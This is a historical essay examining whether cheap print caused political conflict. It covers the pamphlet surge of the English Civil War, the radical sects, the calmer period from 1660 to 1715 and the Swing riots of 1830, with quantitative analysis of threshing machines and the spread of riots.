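They argue in part that censorship before 1640 was too weak for its removal to release much. Lambert played down the Stationers' power to keep political writing out of print. Mendle learned much from her work but thinks she went too far, because the authorities tolerated things in manuscript that they would not tolerate in print. The experiences of individual writers support him. The theologian Joseph Mede did not dare to publish his speculations about the end of the world while Laud was archbishop, and they came out only after 1640. Henry Burton, a Puritan minister who had lost his ears for his writings, recalled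 that under the old regime "many mouths were stopped". But manuscripts held back before 1640 can account for only a small part of the 4,188 titles of 1642, because most of those titles dealt with events of the previous few weeks or months.

The other difficulty is that catalogues count titles, and a title may be a Bible or a single leaf. Pamphlets were usually quartos, with eight pages to each sheet of paper. Suppose, using invented averages, that the 600 titles of a year in the 1630s ran to ten sheets each and the 4,188 titles of 1642 to one and a half. Printers would have set about 6,000 different sheets in the earlier year and 6,300 in the later one, so a sevenfold rise in titles would have required hardly any more typesetting. In *A Quantitative Study of History in the English Short-Title Catalogue (ESTC), 1470–1800* (2015), Lahti, Ilomäki and Tolonen measured both titles and paper for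 works of history, and found that the authors with the most titles were often pamphleteers who used little paper.

Printers had room to expand. Barnard cites a 1582 report in which the Queen's Printer judged that eight or ten printing houses would be enough for all England and Scotland, when London alone had more than twenty. This spare capacity lasted into the next century, and a printer with idle presses could turn to pamphlets within days. The title counts don't show whether printers produced more sheets in total or mainly replaced long books with short ones. The difference may not matter much for politics, because seven short pamphlets that answer one another within a month can do more to keep a quarrel going than one long book.

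The timing of peaks in output suggests that demand for news was at least as important as the end of licensing. Grajzl and Murrell (2024), in *A macroscope of English print culture, 1530–1700*, find peaks in 1642, 1660 and 1689, the years when the war began, the monarchy returned and Parliament settled the crown on William and Mary. Hodder Education's *The printing press* gives about 20,000 titles for the 1640s. Subtracting the totals for 1640 to 1642 leaves roughly 1,800 a year for the rest of the decade, less than half the number for 1642. If lack of control had been enough to produce 4,000 titles a year, output should not have fallen so far under an ordinance that was only partly effective. But 1,800 is still three times the level of the 1630s, and 1643 to 1649 were years of war and revolution as well as weak control, so the figures cannot separate the two causes.

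The surge therefore began as a result of the crisis, but that leaves open what the pamphlets did once they were in circulation.

### What people did with print

Jason Peacey's *Print and Public Politics in the English Revolution* (2013) is the fullest study of this. Peacey worked from account books, diaries, petitions and scraps of printed paper that few people had thought worth keeping. In a review, Magliocco (2014) says the book aims to restore the revolutionary element to accounts of the English Revolution, against revisionists who had left out print.

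Peacey shows that print reached most of the country. Almost every town had someone who sold books, and pedlars carried pamphlets further. After 1640 booksellers and pedlars quickly switched to topical material. By Keay's figures, only about 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women could read, though the shares in London were more than twice as high. But buyers lent their copies and read them aloud, and officials posted and proclaimed government declarations free of charge. Readers were not especially gullible, and they compared reports, learned which printers favoured which side and used the news for their own purposes.

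Print also made Parliament's work more public. Lists of members, reports of votes and accounts of debates, which had once circulated in expensive manuscripts, now appeared in pamphlets and later in weekly newsbooks. Writers looked into members' finances. People who could follow Parliament began to argue that it should answer to them, and Peacey finds this argument among moderates as well as radicals. What they learned disgusted many readers, but often made them more politically active.

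Printing a few hundred copies of a petition cost much less than paying a scribe to write them. Peacey describes how disputes typically escalated. A group with a grievance would first print a petition for members of Parliament only. When nothing happened, it would print an appeal to the public in stronger language. Its opponents would answer in print, and a private complaint would become a public controversy. Organisers also printed tickets telling supporters when and where to gather, and crowds wore them as badges.

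Magliocco finds the argument convincing but thinks Peacey sometimes claims too much for everyday practices and pays too little attention to ideas and language. Peacey also shows how people used print without comparing places that had more of it with places that had less, which is a bigger limitation for this report's question. Such a comparison would be hard to make because almost every town had a bookseller. Print also reached the counties that tried to arrange local neutrality pacts in 1642, so access to pamphlets alone did not make people want to fight.

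Print may have made the conflict harder to end. Hitchman (2017), in *‘They themselves will be the Judges what commands are lawfull’*, studied the pamphlets that defended Parliament between 1642 and 1646. Peter Bland, a young lawyer, published eight of them in six months, explaining to ordinary readers why Parliament's actions were legal. His examples included kings deposed or killed by their subjects, and within weeks he had to pay for a second pamphlet denying that Parliament could lawfully depose Charles. He blamed the printer for leaving out a page. Writers like Bland invited the public to judge the law, and readers reached conclusions that Parliament's leaders had not intended. Hitchman argues that by 1646 this had split the parliamentary side so badly that no settlement was possible. Charles's refusal to accept terms was also a major cause.

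### The Irish rising in the English press

If print helped cause the war, it most likely did so in the winter of 1641–1642. News of the Catholic rising in Ulster reached Westminster on 1 November. The rebels killed several thousand Protestant settlers and drove many more from their homes in the cold. English pamphlets added stories of torture and mass drowning, some true and many invented or copied from accounts of earlier wars. Within a couple of years, English writers put the dead at more than 150,000, probably more than the entire Protestant population of Ireland.

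The reports made English readers afraid of their Catholic neighbours. In mid-November a London tailor named Thomas Beale told the Commons that he had overheard men plotting to murder 108 members of Parliament, and the story was soon in print. The first weekly newsbook appeared at the end of the month and carried Irish news alongside the proceedings of Parliament. The most damaging report was that the rebels had a commission from Charles. The rebels had forged the commission, but the report gave members who already distrusted the king another reason to refuse him command of the army for Ireland.

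Print made the fear national and sustained it from week to week, but people in England would have been afraid in 1641 even without it. Joseph Lister, then a boy near Bradford, later described how a man ran into Pudsey chapel during a service and shouted that the Irish rebels were coming and had almost reached Halifax. The congregation panicked. Horsemen rode out to look and found Protestant refugees from Ireland. No pamphlet started that rumour, though months of printed reports of plots may have made the congregation more ready to believe it. Similar scares about Catholics had broken out in 1640, before the surge in print. Members of Parliament could also learn of the rising from letters from Ireland.

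### The Levellers, Diggers, Fifth Monarchists and Quakers

The best-known radical movements all took shape after the war had started, so they cannot have caused it. Their size is hard to establish, because none kept full membership lists and both supporters and opponents had reasons to exaggerate. The numbers in the table are historians' usual estimates, except for those for the Levellers, which come from the Levellers' own claims.

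| Movement | What it wanted | Numbers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levellers, 1645–1649 | Frequent elections, a wider vote, freedom of religion, equality before the law | Claimed up to 40,000 signatures for a petition | The army crushed its mutinies in 1649 |
| Diggers, 1649–1650 | Common ownership of land | A few dozen at the main colony | Local landowners drove them away |
| Fifth Monarchists, from about 1651 | Government by the godly until Christ returned | At most about 10,000 | Small risings in 1657 and 1661 failed |
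| Quakers, from about 1652 | An end to tithes, paid clergy, oaths and gestures of deference | 35,000 to 60,000 by the early 1660s | Persecuted, but survived as a pacifist church |

The Levellers came closest to power. Their leaders, John Lilburne, Richard Overton and William Walwyn, were writing pamphlets before they formed a party. Como has shown that Overton worked with secret presses, and Walwyn was already attacking the licensing ordinance in 1644. By 1647 they had allies in Parliament's New Model Army, where soldiers were angry about unpaid wages and afraid of prosecution for things they had done in the war. In October a group of soldiers and civilians drew up the *Agreement of the People*, a proposed written constitution. It called for a new Parliament every two years, with seats in proportion to population, and denied Parliament certain powers, including the power to compel anyone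 in matters of religion or force anyone to serve in war.

The army's council debated the *Agreement* at Putney, outside London, from 28 October. Colonel Thomas Rainsborough argued that "the poorest he that is in England" had a life to live as much as the greatest, and should not be bound by a government he had no voice in choosing. Henry Ireton, Cromwell's son-in-law, replied that only men with property had a lasting stake in the country, and that if natural right gave everyone a vote, it could also give everyone a share of other people's land. The Levellers later compromised by excluding servants and men who lived on alms from the vote, and they never proposed votes for women.

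The generals ended the debates in November. At a muster near Ware, some soldiers wore printed copies of the *Agreement* in their hats, and the officers had one of them shot. When more regiments mutinied in 1649, Cromwell surprised them at Burford, executed three men and ended the Levellers' power in the army. The Levellers had played little part in the most revolutionary act of the period, when officers and their allies in Parliament put the king on trial. Lilburne objected to the court they used.

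The Diggers began in April 1649, when Gerrard Winstanley and a few others planted vegetables on common land at St George's Hill in Surrey. Winstanley taught that God had made the earth a "common treasury" and that private landownership was the root of oppression, but he rejected violence. Neighbours trampled the crops, landowners brought lawsuits, and a year later a local parson's men burned the last huts. A handful of similar colonies collapsed at about the same time.

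The Fifth Monarchists took their name from the Book of Daniel, which they read as predicting four empires and then a kingdom of Christ. They hoped that the assembly of godly men the army summoned in 1653 would prepare for this kingdom, but they were a small minority in it and it lasted only five months. Thomas Venner, a cooper, led about fifty of them in a rising in London in January 1661. They held out for several days before soldiers killed or captured them.

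The Quakers were the largest of these movements and the only one that lasted. George Fox and other preachers won converts in the north of England from 1652 by teaching that each person had an inner light from God and needed no priest. They published a great deal and distributed their writings efficiently. Their refusal to pay tithes or take off their hats to social superiors alarmed landowners, and many people feared that they would take up arms. After Venner's rising, Fox and other leaders declared that Quakers would never fight.

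The highest figures in the table add up to only about 110,000 people, or roughly 2 per cent of the population. The figures do not show that print created these groups. The Levellers depended on an army angry about pay, and the Quakers spread largely through travelling preachers. But a movement with few rich supporters and no seats in Parliament could hardly have organised nationally without pamphlets, so print made radical politics possible on a larger scale than before.

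### Hill's reading and the Ranters

Hill thinks the important change was in who could write. Anyone who could persuade a printer that their work would make money could now get into print. He estimates that people without a university education wrote most of the 20,000 or so books and pamphlets of 1640–1660. They did not know Latin or the rules of academic argument, and they took their ideas from the Bible and their own experience. In 1640 a cobbler named Samuel How published a sermon arguing that uneducated men made better preachers than scholars. Hill suspects that some of these ideas had survived underground since the Lollards, the heretics of the late Middle Ages, and surfaced when the censors disappeared, though he admits that nobody can fully establish this.

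Critics say Hill relied too much on printed sources, too many of them hostile to the radicals. He cites radicals in Chelmsford who supposedly held that the Bible gave no basis for masters and servants or for a nobility. His source is a royalist tract of 1647, whose author wanted readers to think Parliament's supporters held such views. Healey shows how far journalists would go, citing pamphlets of 1641 that described naked Adamites, worshippers of Saturn and Jupiter, and invented women with names such as Agnes Anabaptist and Ruth Rakehell. Some of this was a joke, but nervous readers believed it.

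J. C. Davis took the criticism furthest in *Fear, Myth and History* (1986), a study of the Ranters. Hill and other historians had described the Ranters as a movement around 1650 whose members believed that God was in everyone, denied that sin existed and practised free love. Davis argued that there was no such movement. He found no organisation, only a few writers, including Abiezer Coppe and Laurence Clarkson, who disagreed on important points. Most of the stories of orgies and blasphemy came from sensational pamphlets of 1650 and 1651. He thought that these pamphlets expressed a fear of what would happen if religious order broke down, and that left-wing historians looking for a radical tradition revived the stories in the twentieth century.

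Hill and several other historians replied that Davis had set the standard too high. People at the time, including Quakers who had met Ranters, wrote of them as real. Parliament passed an act against their opinions in 1650, and Coppe and Clarkson went to prison. A loose group of people with similar views can exist without leaders or agreed doctrines. The evidence supports this reply for a few preachers and their followers, but Davis's doubts about the Ranters' numbers and the reported orgies have held up well.

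His argument also suggests that the information channel can work in conservatives' favor. Cheap print spread radical ideas, but it probably spread fear of radicals to more people, and that fear helped conservatives. Thomas Edwards, a Presbyterian minister, filled three volumes of *Gangraena* (1646) with reports of heresies to turn Parliament against toleration. In 1660 many landowners welcomed the king back partly because they feared Quakers.

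### What 57,863 texts were about

The economists Grajzl and Murrell used a computer to sort almost all the available texts, rather than relying on famous pamphlets. They took 57,863 English texts from before 1700, containing 83 million words after processing, and used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts, without being given the topics in advance. It treats each text as a mixture of topics, so a pamphlet might be 40 per cent about church government and 20 per cent about war. They tried models with 10 to 200 topics and chose 110 because adding more improved the fit only slightly. They named each topic after reading the words and texts most closely associated with it, and grouped the topics into eleven themes, including religion, science and institutions.

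For each year t they measured attention to a theme as

attention = ln(words on the theme ÷ population)

and estimated how attention to the three themes depended on its own past:

yₜ = c + B₁yₜ₋₁ + B₂yₜ₋₂ + B₃yₜ₋₃ + dt + eₜ

Here yₜ lists the three attention figures, the B terms measure the influence of the previous three years, and dt is a steady upward trend. Grajzl and Murrell separate the remainder, eₜ, which the past does not predict, into shocks to religion, science and institutions. Attention to institutions was unusually high from 1636 to 1647, and the largest shocks to religion came in the 1650s. They conclude that the Civil War did not spur debate on institutions and that, more plausibly, such debate helped to bring on the revolution.

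The dates do not support such a firm conclusion. The period 1636–1647 includes all of the first civil war and the crisis before it. The published series is a five-year moving average centred on each year, so the figure for 1639 already includes 1641, when the surge in pamphlets began. Only the first two or three years of the period clearly predate the surge. To separate the shocks, Grajzl and Murrell also assume that a sudden change in religious debate can affect writing about institutions in the same year, but not the reverse. The two were hard to tell apart in 1641, when Parliament was debating whether to abolish bishops, a question both religious and constitutional. Grajzl and Murrell placed their two topics on church government under institutions.

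The collection includes only about half of the more than 125,000 works in the catalogues its makers used, and it favours first editions, so a pamphlet that sold out five times counts once. It is therefore better evidence of what authors were writing than of what people were reading. It also omits reports of court cases, where much of English constitutional law developed.

The finding is still a useful check on hindsight, and it conflicts less with the fame of the Levellers than it first seems to. Attention to the topic Grajzl and Murrell call Constitutional Rules did rise in the 1640s, as it had in the 1550s and would again in the 1680s. But they count words, so one thick volume of sermons counts for more than dozens of Leveller pamphlets, however original the pamphlets were. The radicals' fame also owes a good deal to later readers. Hill notes that publishers after 1695 reprinted Milton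 but not the Levellers or the Diggers. William Clarke, the army's secretary, took down the Putney debates in shorthand, and nobody printed his record until 1891.

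## England from 1660 to 1715: a freer press without a second civil war

After the monarchy returned in 1660, political printing in England expanded twice more, first from 1679 and then, for longer, from 1695. England also had plots, riots, a rebellion and a successful invasion, but no second civil war. These decades are useful to compare with the 1640s because the country, its religious quarrels and its printing technology were much the same.

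### The Licensing Act and the Exclusion Crisis

Charles II's government brought back control of the press with the Licensing Act, which came into force in June 1662. According to Reed's *The Nichols Collection, 1666–1737*, the Act allowed printing only in London, York and the universities, and put bishops in charge of approving religious books. Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, became Surveyor of the Presses in 1663 and held a monopoly on printed news for two years. In October 1663 he oversaw the arrest of the printer John Twyn, whom a court sentenced to be hanged, disembowelled and quartered for printing treasonable tracts. From 1665 the government published its own newspaper, soon called the *London Gazette*, which had little competition.

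The Licensing Act was temporary, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. In 1678 a clergyman named Titus Oates invented a Catholic plot to kill Charles II, and courts sent at least 22 innocent men to their deaths. A new Parliament met in March 1679 and took up a bill to exclude the king's Catholic brother and heir, James, from the throne. Charles suspended the session at the end of May (Kenyon, *The Exclusion Crisis, Part II*), and the Act lapsed because Parliament was no longer sitting to renew it. As in 1641, the political crisis came first and ended control of the press.

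Printers responded at once, and by the end of 1679 more newspapers were appearing than at any time since 1649. To help readers keep track, a London publisher issued *A Complete Catalogue of All the Stitched Books and Single Sheets* printed since the plot came to light. It gave the length of each item, and many were short. The trial of a man named Staley filled three sheets, and an account of how his remains were dug up filled one. The supporters of exclusion became known as Whigs and its opponents as Tories, and both appealed to the public in print.

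The situation in 1679 resembled 1640 in other ways too. Presbyterians in Scotland rebelled that summer, Parliament distrusted the king, and many people feared a Catholic takeover. But Charles II had a small permanent army, and his troops defeated the Scots within about a month. The House of Lords rejected exclusion in 1680. Charles dismissed three Parliaments in two years. Rising customs revenue and money from Louis XIV of France then allowed him to rule without one until his death in 1685.

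Most of the newspapers had disappeared by 1683. Licensing did not return until 1685, so its absence was not enough to keep them going. Prosecutions closed some, and demand fell as the crisis passed. In 1689 the number of titles peaked even though licensing was legally in force.

### The revolution of 1688–89

James II came to the throne in 1685 and quickly defeated a rebellion in the west of England led by the Duke of Monmouth, Charles's illegitimate son. More than 1,000 rebels died in the fighting, and the government executed about 300 more after trials. James then enlarged the army, promoted Catholics and tried to pack Parliament with supporters. In 1688 seven leading Englishmen invited his Dutch son-in-law, William of Orange, to intervene. William landed in November with about 15,000 soldiers. Many of James's officers deserted, James fled to France, and Parliament gave the crown jointly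 to William and his wife Mary.

There was little fighting in England, but crowds attacked Catholic chapels and houses. In December a rumour that disbanded Irish soldiers were burning towns and killing Protestants caused panic in at least nineteen counties. The panic resembled the scare at Pudsey in 1641, but this time it did not lead to war between two English armies. One reason is that James had left the country, so his English supporters had nobody to fight for.

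The revolution can be called bloodless only in England. Elsewhere, James's supporters, the Jacobites, fought. In Scotland they won a battle at Killiecrankie in 1689, but their commander was killed and they soon lost the campaign. James went to Ireland with French help and held much of the island until William beat him at the Boyne in 1690. The next year, between 5,000 and 7,000 men died in one day at Aughrim.

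### The end of licensing in 1695

Parliament renewed licensing for two years in 1693 and let it lapse for good in May 1695. John Locke and his friend Edward Clarke, a Whig member of Parliament, had campaigned against it, and Kazan, in a thesis on the Act, notes that recent scholars stress the role of such thinkers. But Kazan also quotes the Victorian historian Macaulay, who found that the Commons' stated objections were all about details and did not mention the principle of a free press. The Literary Encyclopedia's *Lapse of the Licensing Act* (2005) attributes the lapse largely to dislike of the Stationers' monopoly, and Reed mentions divisions in Parliament and a shortage of time.

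The government could still punish authors after publication, and it prosecuted Daniel Defoe for seditious libel over a satire he published in 1702. But, as the historian Jeremy Black points out, anybody could now start a newspaper. A newspaper needed no special equipment, so a printer could try one and go back to other work if it failed. The *Post Boy* and the *Flying Post* began in 1695, and the first London daily, the *Daily Courant*, in 1702. There had been no newspapers outside London before 1695. Hannah Barker counts a handful of provincial papers in the following decade, more than twenty by the early 1720s and more than forty by mid-century.

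The effect on newspapers was in the same direction as that of 1641, to which an essay published by Gale compares it, but it was slower. Annual output rose from under a million copies in 1690 to fourteen million in 1780, or about 3 per cent a year, according to History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century*. The number of titles had risen sevenfold between the 1630s and 1642. Print runs were also small. The *Gazette* was probably printing only about 2,400 copies of each issue by 1713, according to *‘the most universal Intelligencers’*, although each copy had several readers.

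### Plots, riots and the rising of 1715

Politics after 1695 was bitter. In 1696 the government uncovered a plot to ambush and kill William III. Under Queen Anne (1702–1714), Whigs and Tories fought frequent elections, and each party had newspapers that attacked the other.

The clearest case of print leading to disorder began in 1709, when Henry Sacheverell, a Tory clergyman, preached that Whigs and Protestant dissenters were betraying the Church of England. Printers sold perhaps 100,000 copies of the sermon. When the Whig government put him on trial the next year, crowds in London wrecked six dissenting chapels. The Tories then won a large majority at the general election, so people expressed most of the anger Sacheverell had stirred up by voting. In the summer of 1715, after the Whigs returned to power under George I, rioters attacked more than forty chapels, and Parliament passed the Riot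 Act in response.

That autumn the Earl of Mar raised a Jacobite army in Scotland to put James II's son on the throne. Several thousand Scots joined him, but few people in England did. A Jacobite force that marched into Lancashire surrendered at Preston in November, and only about 460 of the nearly 1,500 men captured were English.

Political violence killed perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people in England over these 55 years, based on the usual figures for Monmouth's rebellion, the skirmishes of 1688, the executions and the fighting at Preston. Even 4,000 would be only about 2 per cent of the 190,000 who died in the civil wars, many of them from disease. Scotland and especially Ireland fared much worse. England also fought France for most of the years from 1689 to 1713, and those wars killed far more Englishmen than any domestic conflict of the period.

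### Parliament, public credit and the Bank of England

The best-known explanation for England's later stability is that the revolution gave the government a way to pay for wars, which Charles I had lacked. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) begins with the difficulty of lending to a king. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal. Charles later cut the rate to 8 per cent, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London.

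A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay, but North and Weingast argue that this reason fails in wartime, when his survival is at risk and he cares less about the future. A simple version of the argument shows why. Suppose that being able to borrow is worth v a year to the king, and that he values each year at a fraction δ of the year before. Future credit is then worth

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv ÷ (1 − δ)

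and he repays only debts smaller than this. If v is £50,000 and δ is 0.9, he will repay up to £450,000. If a war reduces δ to 0.5, the limit drops to £50,000, and seizing £130,000 of bullion begins to look worthwhile.

After 1688 the king could no longer make that choice alone. Parliament voted taxes in advance to cover the interest on each long-term loan, had to approve any change in the loan's terms, and gained the right to audit spending. In 1694 it let the subscribers to a £1.2 million loan form the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's permission. Investors took up a third of the loan on the first day.

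| | Government spending | Government debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.8 million | £1.1 million |
| 1697 | £7.9 million | £16.7 million |
| 1714 | £6.2 million | £36.2 million |

Government debt rose from 2 or 3 per cent of national income to about 40 per cent in nine years. William's war with France cost far more than Charles I's campaigns against the Scots, yet it caused no constitutional breakdown. The debt may also have made people loyal to the new regime, because after 1694 anyone who had lent to it had to worry that a restored Stuart king would refuse to pay. According to Jha's evidence, investments had the opposite effect in the 1640s, when overseas shares turned members of Parliament against the king.

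### Critics who see gradual change

North and Weingast treat the fall in interest rates, from 14 per cent on the first long-term loans to 3 per cent in the 1730s, as a sign of growing trust. But the 14 per cent loans date from 1693 and 1694, about five years after the revolution, and the Crown had previously borrowed small sums at 6 to 30 per cent. Lenders were evidently slow to trust the new arrangements. Murrell (2017), in *Design and evolution in institutional development*, summarises similar findings. Gregory Clark found that 1688 had little effect on private rates of return, and Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

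Murrell argues that the revolution changed little by itself. He examined the Bill of Rights of 1689 and the Act of Settlement of 1701 clause by clause and found that the clauses that lasted mostly confirmed existing practice, while the new ones mostly failed. He then estimated when each of fifty data series on English society changed course, and 1688 did not stand out among the dates. On this view, which he takes from Friedrich Hayek, English institutions developed by trial and error over centuries, and the abolition of Star Chamber in 1641 mattered at least as much as anything in 1689.

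The series are a good test of whether 1688 transformed the economy but a weaker test of whether it prevented civil war, since an institution that stops a rare disaster need not change any series in an ordinary year. Cox (2012) also lists access to credit among the things that did change after the revolution. Whether the rules of 1689 were new may not matter much for the question of disorder, because Parliament had met irregularly under every Stuart king and met every year from 1689.

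### Pincus's modern revolution

In *1688: The First Modern Revolution* (2009), Steve Pincus argues that the revolution was popular, violent and divisive enough to compare with France in 1789, rather than a calm affair among aristocrats. Mark Knights summarises the argument in a review for Reviews in History. In Pincus's account, England was urbanising faster than anywhere else in Europe, and its commerce and public debate had created a new kind of politics. James II wanted a centralised Catholic state on the French model, with a strong army and close surveillance, while the Whigs wanted a manufacturing economy, a national bank and religious toleration. Pincus considers both programmes modern and sees the revolution as a clash between them.

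If Pincus is right, commercial change did produce a revolution in this period, and the contrast with the 1640s is weaker. Knights accepts much of this but objects that Pincus barely compares 1688 with the mid-century revolution and stops in 1696, when the Whigs were unusually strong. By 1710 the Tories had recovered and were contesting the revolution's principles again. Pincus replied that if he rewrote the book, he would describe one revolutionary period lasting from the 1620s to the 1720s. That would make the civil war and the later calm parts of a single process, and it would be hard to connect the violence with print or commerce, because both were still growing when the violence died down.

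### Memory, toleration and population

People who had lived through the civil war did not want another. During the Exclusion Crisis, writers on both sides used the memory of the 1640s against their opponents. Pierce shows this in *The Devil and the Detail* through the example of the clergyman John Nalson. Tories warned that "forty-one is come again", which probably helped turn moderate opinion against the Whigs. Print spread the warning across the country, as it had spread reports of massacre in 1641.

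The Toleration Act of 1689 let most Protestant dissenters worship legally, though it did not admit them to public office and did not cover Catholics. It removed a grievance that had driven many of Parliament's supporters in the 1640s but created a new one for Tories such as Sacheverell, so its effect on riots was mixed.

Goldstone's theory suggests that population change also helped England avoid a second civil war. The population stopped growing in the 1650s and was slightly smaller in the 1680s, which eased the pressure on wages and food prices. This would have made governing easier under any constitution.

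### Learning or institutions?

These explanations apply to different years, so the crises can help to separate them.

| | 1640–1642 | 1679–1681 | 1689–1715 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of political print | Very fast | Fast | Steady |
| Living memory of civil war | No | Yes | Fading |
| Permanent army | No | Small | Larger, with Parliament's consent |
| Money to fight a war | No | Enough for a short one | Yes |
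| Parliament every year | Not before the crisis | No | Yes |
| Toleration of dissenters | No | No | Yes |
| Civil war in England | Yes | No | No |

The Exclusion Crisis is the most useful of the three cases because England got through it before it had annual parliaments, the Toleration Act or the Bank of England. Those institutions may explain the calm under Anne, but not the calm of 1681, which can be explained by memory of the civil war, an army and a king with enough money. The case gives some support to the view that cheap print was a one-time shock which the English learned to absorb, but it equally supports the view that a government which can pay its soldiers survives a hostile press.

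France helps to choose between them. It too had been through such a shock, when its printers produced about 5,000 pamphlets during the Fronde, the revolts of 1648 to 1653. In 1788 its king ran out of credit and had to call the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614. Censorship broke down, pamphlets multiplied, and revolution followed within a year. By then nobody alive remembered the Fronde, and whatever the French had learned from it did not protect a bankrupt monarchy. The surge of print again came after the king's finances had failed.

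## The Swing riots of 1830–1832 and the threshing machine

Machines put few people out of work in seventeenth-century England, so its crises provide little evidence about the displacement channel. The Swing riots are a much better test. In the autumn of 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England smashed threshing machines, set fire to barns and demanded higher wages. The riots were named after Captain Swing, a mythical leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters to farmers and clergymen. Researchers can map both the machines and the riots parish by parish.

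### Threshing by hand and by machine

Threshing loosens grain from its husks. Labourers did it in barns with a flail, a stick hinged to a long handle, which they swung overhead. The work was slow and tiring, but it gave them employment in the months when there was little to do in the fields. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) reports that threshing provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. It quotes a landowner from Canterbury whose parish had no threshing machines and 23 barns, in which at least fifteen men could find work threshing until May.

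Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, and most farmers who bought one did so after 1810. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Women and boys could operate it, so farmers no longer needed men to thresh. In 1834 winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher in places with machines than in places without them, while summer unemployment was no different.

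### The course of the riots

The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and stayed mostly there until October. A court gave the first machine-breakers four days in prison, when it could have transported them for seven years, and the protests spread soon afterwards. In November they reached most of the grain-growing counties of the south-east, East Anglia and the Midlands. A new Whig government took office that month and had arrested about 2,000 people by the end of the year. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. The riots were largely over by March 1831. The rioters destroyed a great deal of property but killed nobody.

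Caprettini and Voth count more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties between 1830 and 1832. Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, sorted by type the 2,818 that took place in England up to early April 1831. Arson was the most common, with 1,306 cases, followed by 538 attacks on threshing machines, 289 disputes over wages, 270 threatening letters and 254 robberies. Only 35 incidents involved industrial machines. About a fifth of the incidents were attacks on the machine that had taken the labourers' work, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the displacement channel.

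### Machines and riots in 9,674 parishes

No official list of threshing machines exists, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830. They found 549 advertisements that mentioned a machine, either because a farm that had one was for sale or to let, or because a manufacturer was listing his customers. Including machines described in official farm surveys, they located about 600, in 5.3 per cent of the 9,674 parishes they studied in England and Wales.

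The probability of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a recorded threshing machine and 13.6 per cent in parishes without one. The link persisted when Caprettini and Voth controlled for population density, the share of farm workers, the ratio of men to women and the distance to the first riots. Each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots.

This could still be misleading, because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, and some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used heavy clay soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and most British clays held too much water to grow it easily. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. They also had fewer riots, and dividing one difference by the other gives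 the effect of a machine:

riots per machine = 0.218 fewer riots ÷ 0.034 fewer machines ≈ 6.4

Caprettini and Voth checked whether soil was linked to the riots in some other way. They found no differences between heavy and light soils in population density, poor relief, the share of people in farming or unrest before 1830. The check on earlier unrest is the most relevant, but they could find only 679 incidents in about seventy years, so it might have missed a modest difference. It also cannot rule out a cause that appeared just before the riots, such as a poor wheat harvest, which would have hurt the light-soil parishes most and left their labourers with less grain to thresh, even by hand.

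Threshing machines were less strongly associated with riots where labourers had other options. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from the nearest of fifteen manufacturing centres. The association was only a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half, probably because people who lost their winter work could move to a town. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had once kept a cow or a few sheep. Both comparisons rely on simple correlations, because the soil method is too imprecise when applied to half the sample.

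### How many of the riots did machines cause?

Judging by the raw gap in riot rates, threshing machines account for only about 5 per cent of the parishes that rioted. Parishes with a recorded machine were 12.5 percentage points more likely to riot, but they made up only 5.3 per cent of all parishes. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.66 per cent of all parishes, or about 64 of the roughly 1,380 that had a riot.

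The soil estimate of 6.36 riots per machine is too high. Parishes had an average of 0.062 machines, so at that rate machines would have caused 0.39 riots per parish, or about 3,800 in total. The actual average was 0.31 riots per parish, or about 800 fewer in total.

Missing records explain much of the difference between these results. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had any record of one being advertised. The 320 make up 23 per cent of all parishes with a riot, so the figure of 5 per cent is almost certainly too low. Many parishes with no recorded machine did have one, which makes parishes with and without machines look more alike than they were. The table shows how much this could matter if riots were as common in parishes with unrecorded machines as in those with recorded ones, and if machines caused the whole difference.

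| Share of machine parishes that left a record | Parishes with a machine | Chance of a riot without a machine | Riot-hit parishes explained by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 13.6% | 5% |
| One in three | 16% | 12.0% | 16% |
| One in nine | 48% | 3.5% | 76% |

The bottom row uses the rate among the 320 attacked parishes. That rate leaves out machines known only from the farm surveys, so the true share of parishes with a record was probably higher.

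Missing records also inflate the soil estimate, because it credits each recorded machine with riots that unrecorded machines caused. If only one machine in nine left a record, 6.4 riots per recorded machine would be about 0.7 per real one. But this cannot explain why the total is too high. If the true effect of a machine is β, the true average number of machines is m and a share p of them left a record, then

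(β ÷ p) × (p × m) = β × m

and p cancels out. The excess must come from somewhere else. It may be chance, since the margin of error runs from about 3.2 to 9.5 riots per machine, or from 64 to 192 per cent of all the riots. Records may also have been less complete on light soil than on heavy soil, or soil may have affected the riots in some other way.

Threshing machines almost certainly made riots more likely and contributed to well over 5 per cent of them. The evidence is too weak to establish whether they caused a quarter of the riots or most of them.

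### How the riots spread

Many labourers rioted because people in the next village had. Aidt and colleagues followed 10,335 English parishes week by week for 40 weeks. Soil, crops and machines hardly changed in that time, so the researchers could compare each parish with itself before and after a riot nearby. One extra riot within 10 kilometres raised the number expected in a parish the following week by 0.0029, more than half the weekly average of 0.0054. A typical parish had 34 others within that distance, so each riot led to about 0.1 more in the area a week later. During the worst weeks of the autumn, each riot led to more than one other, which is why the riots grew so fast.

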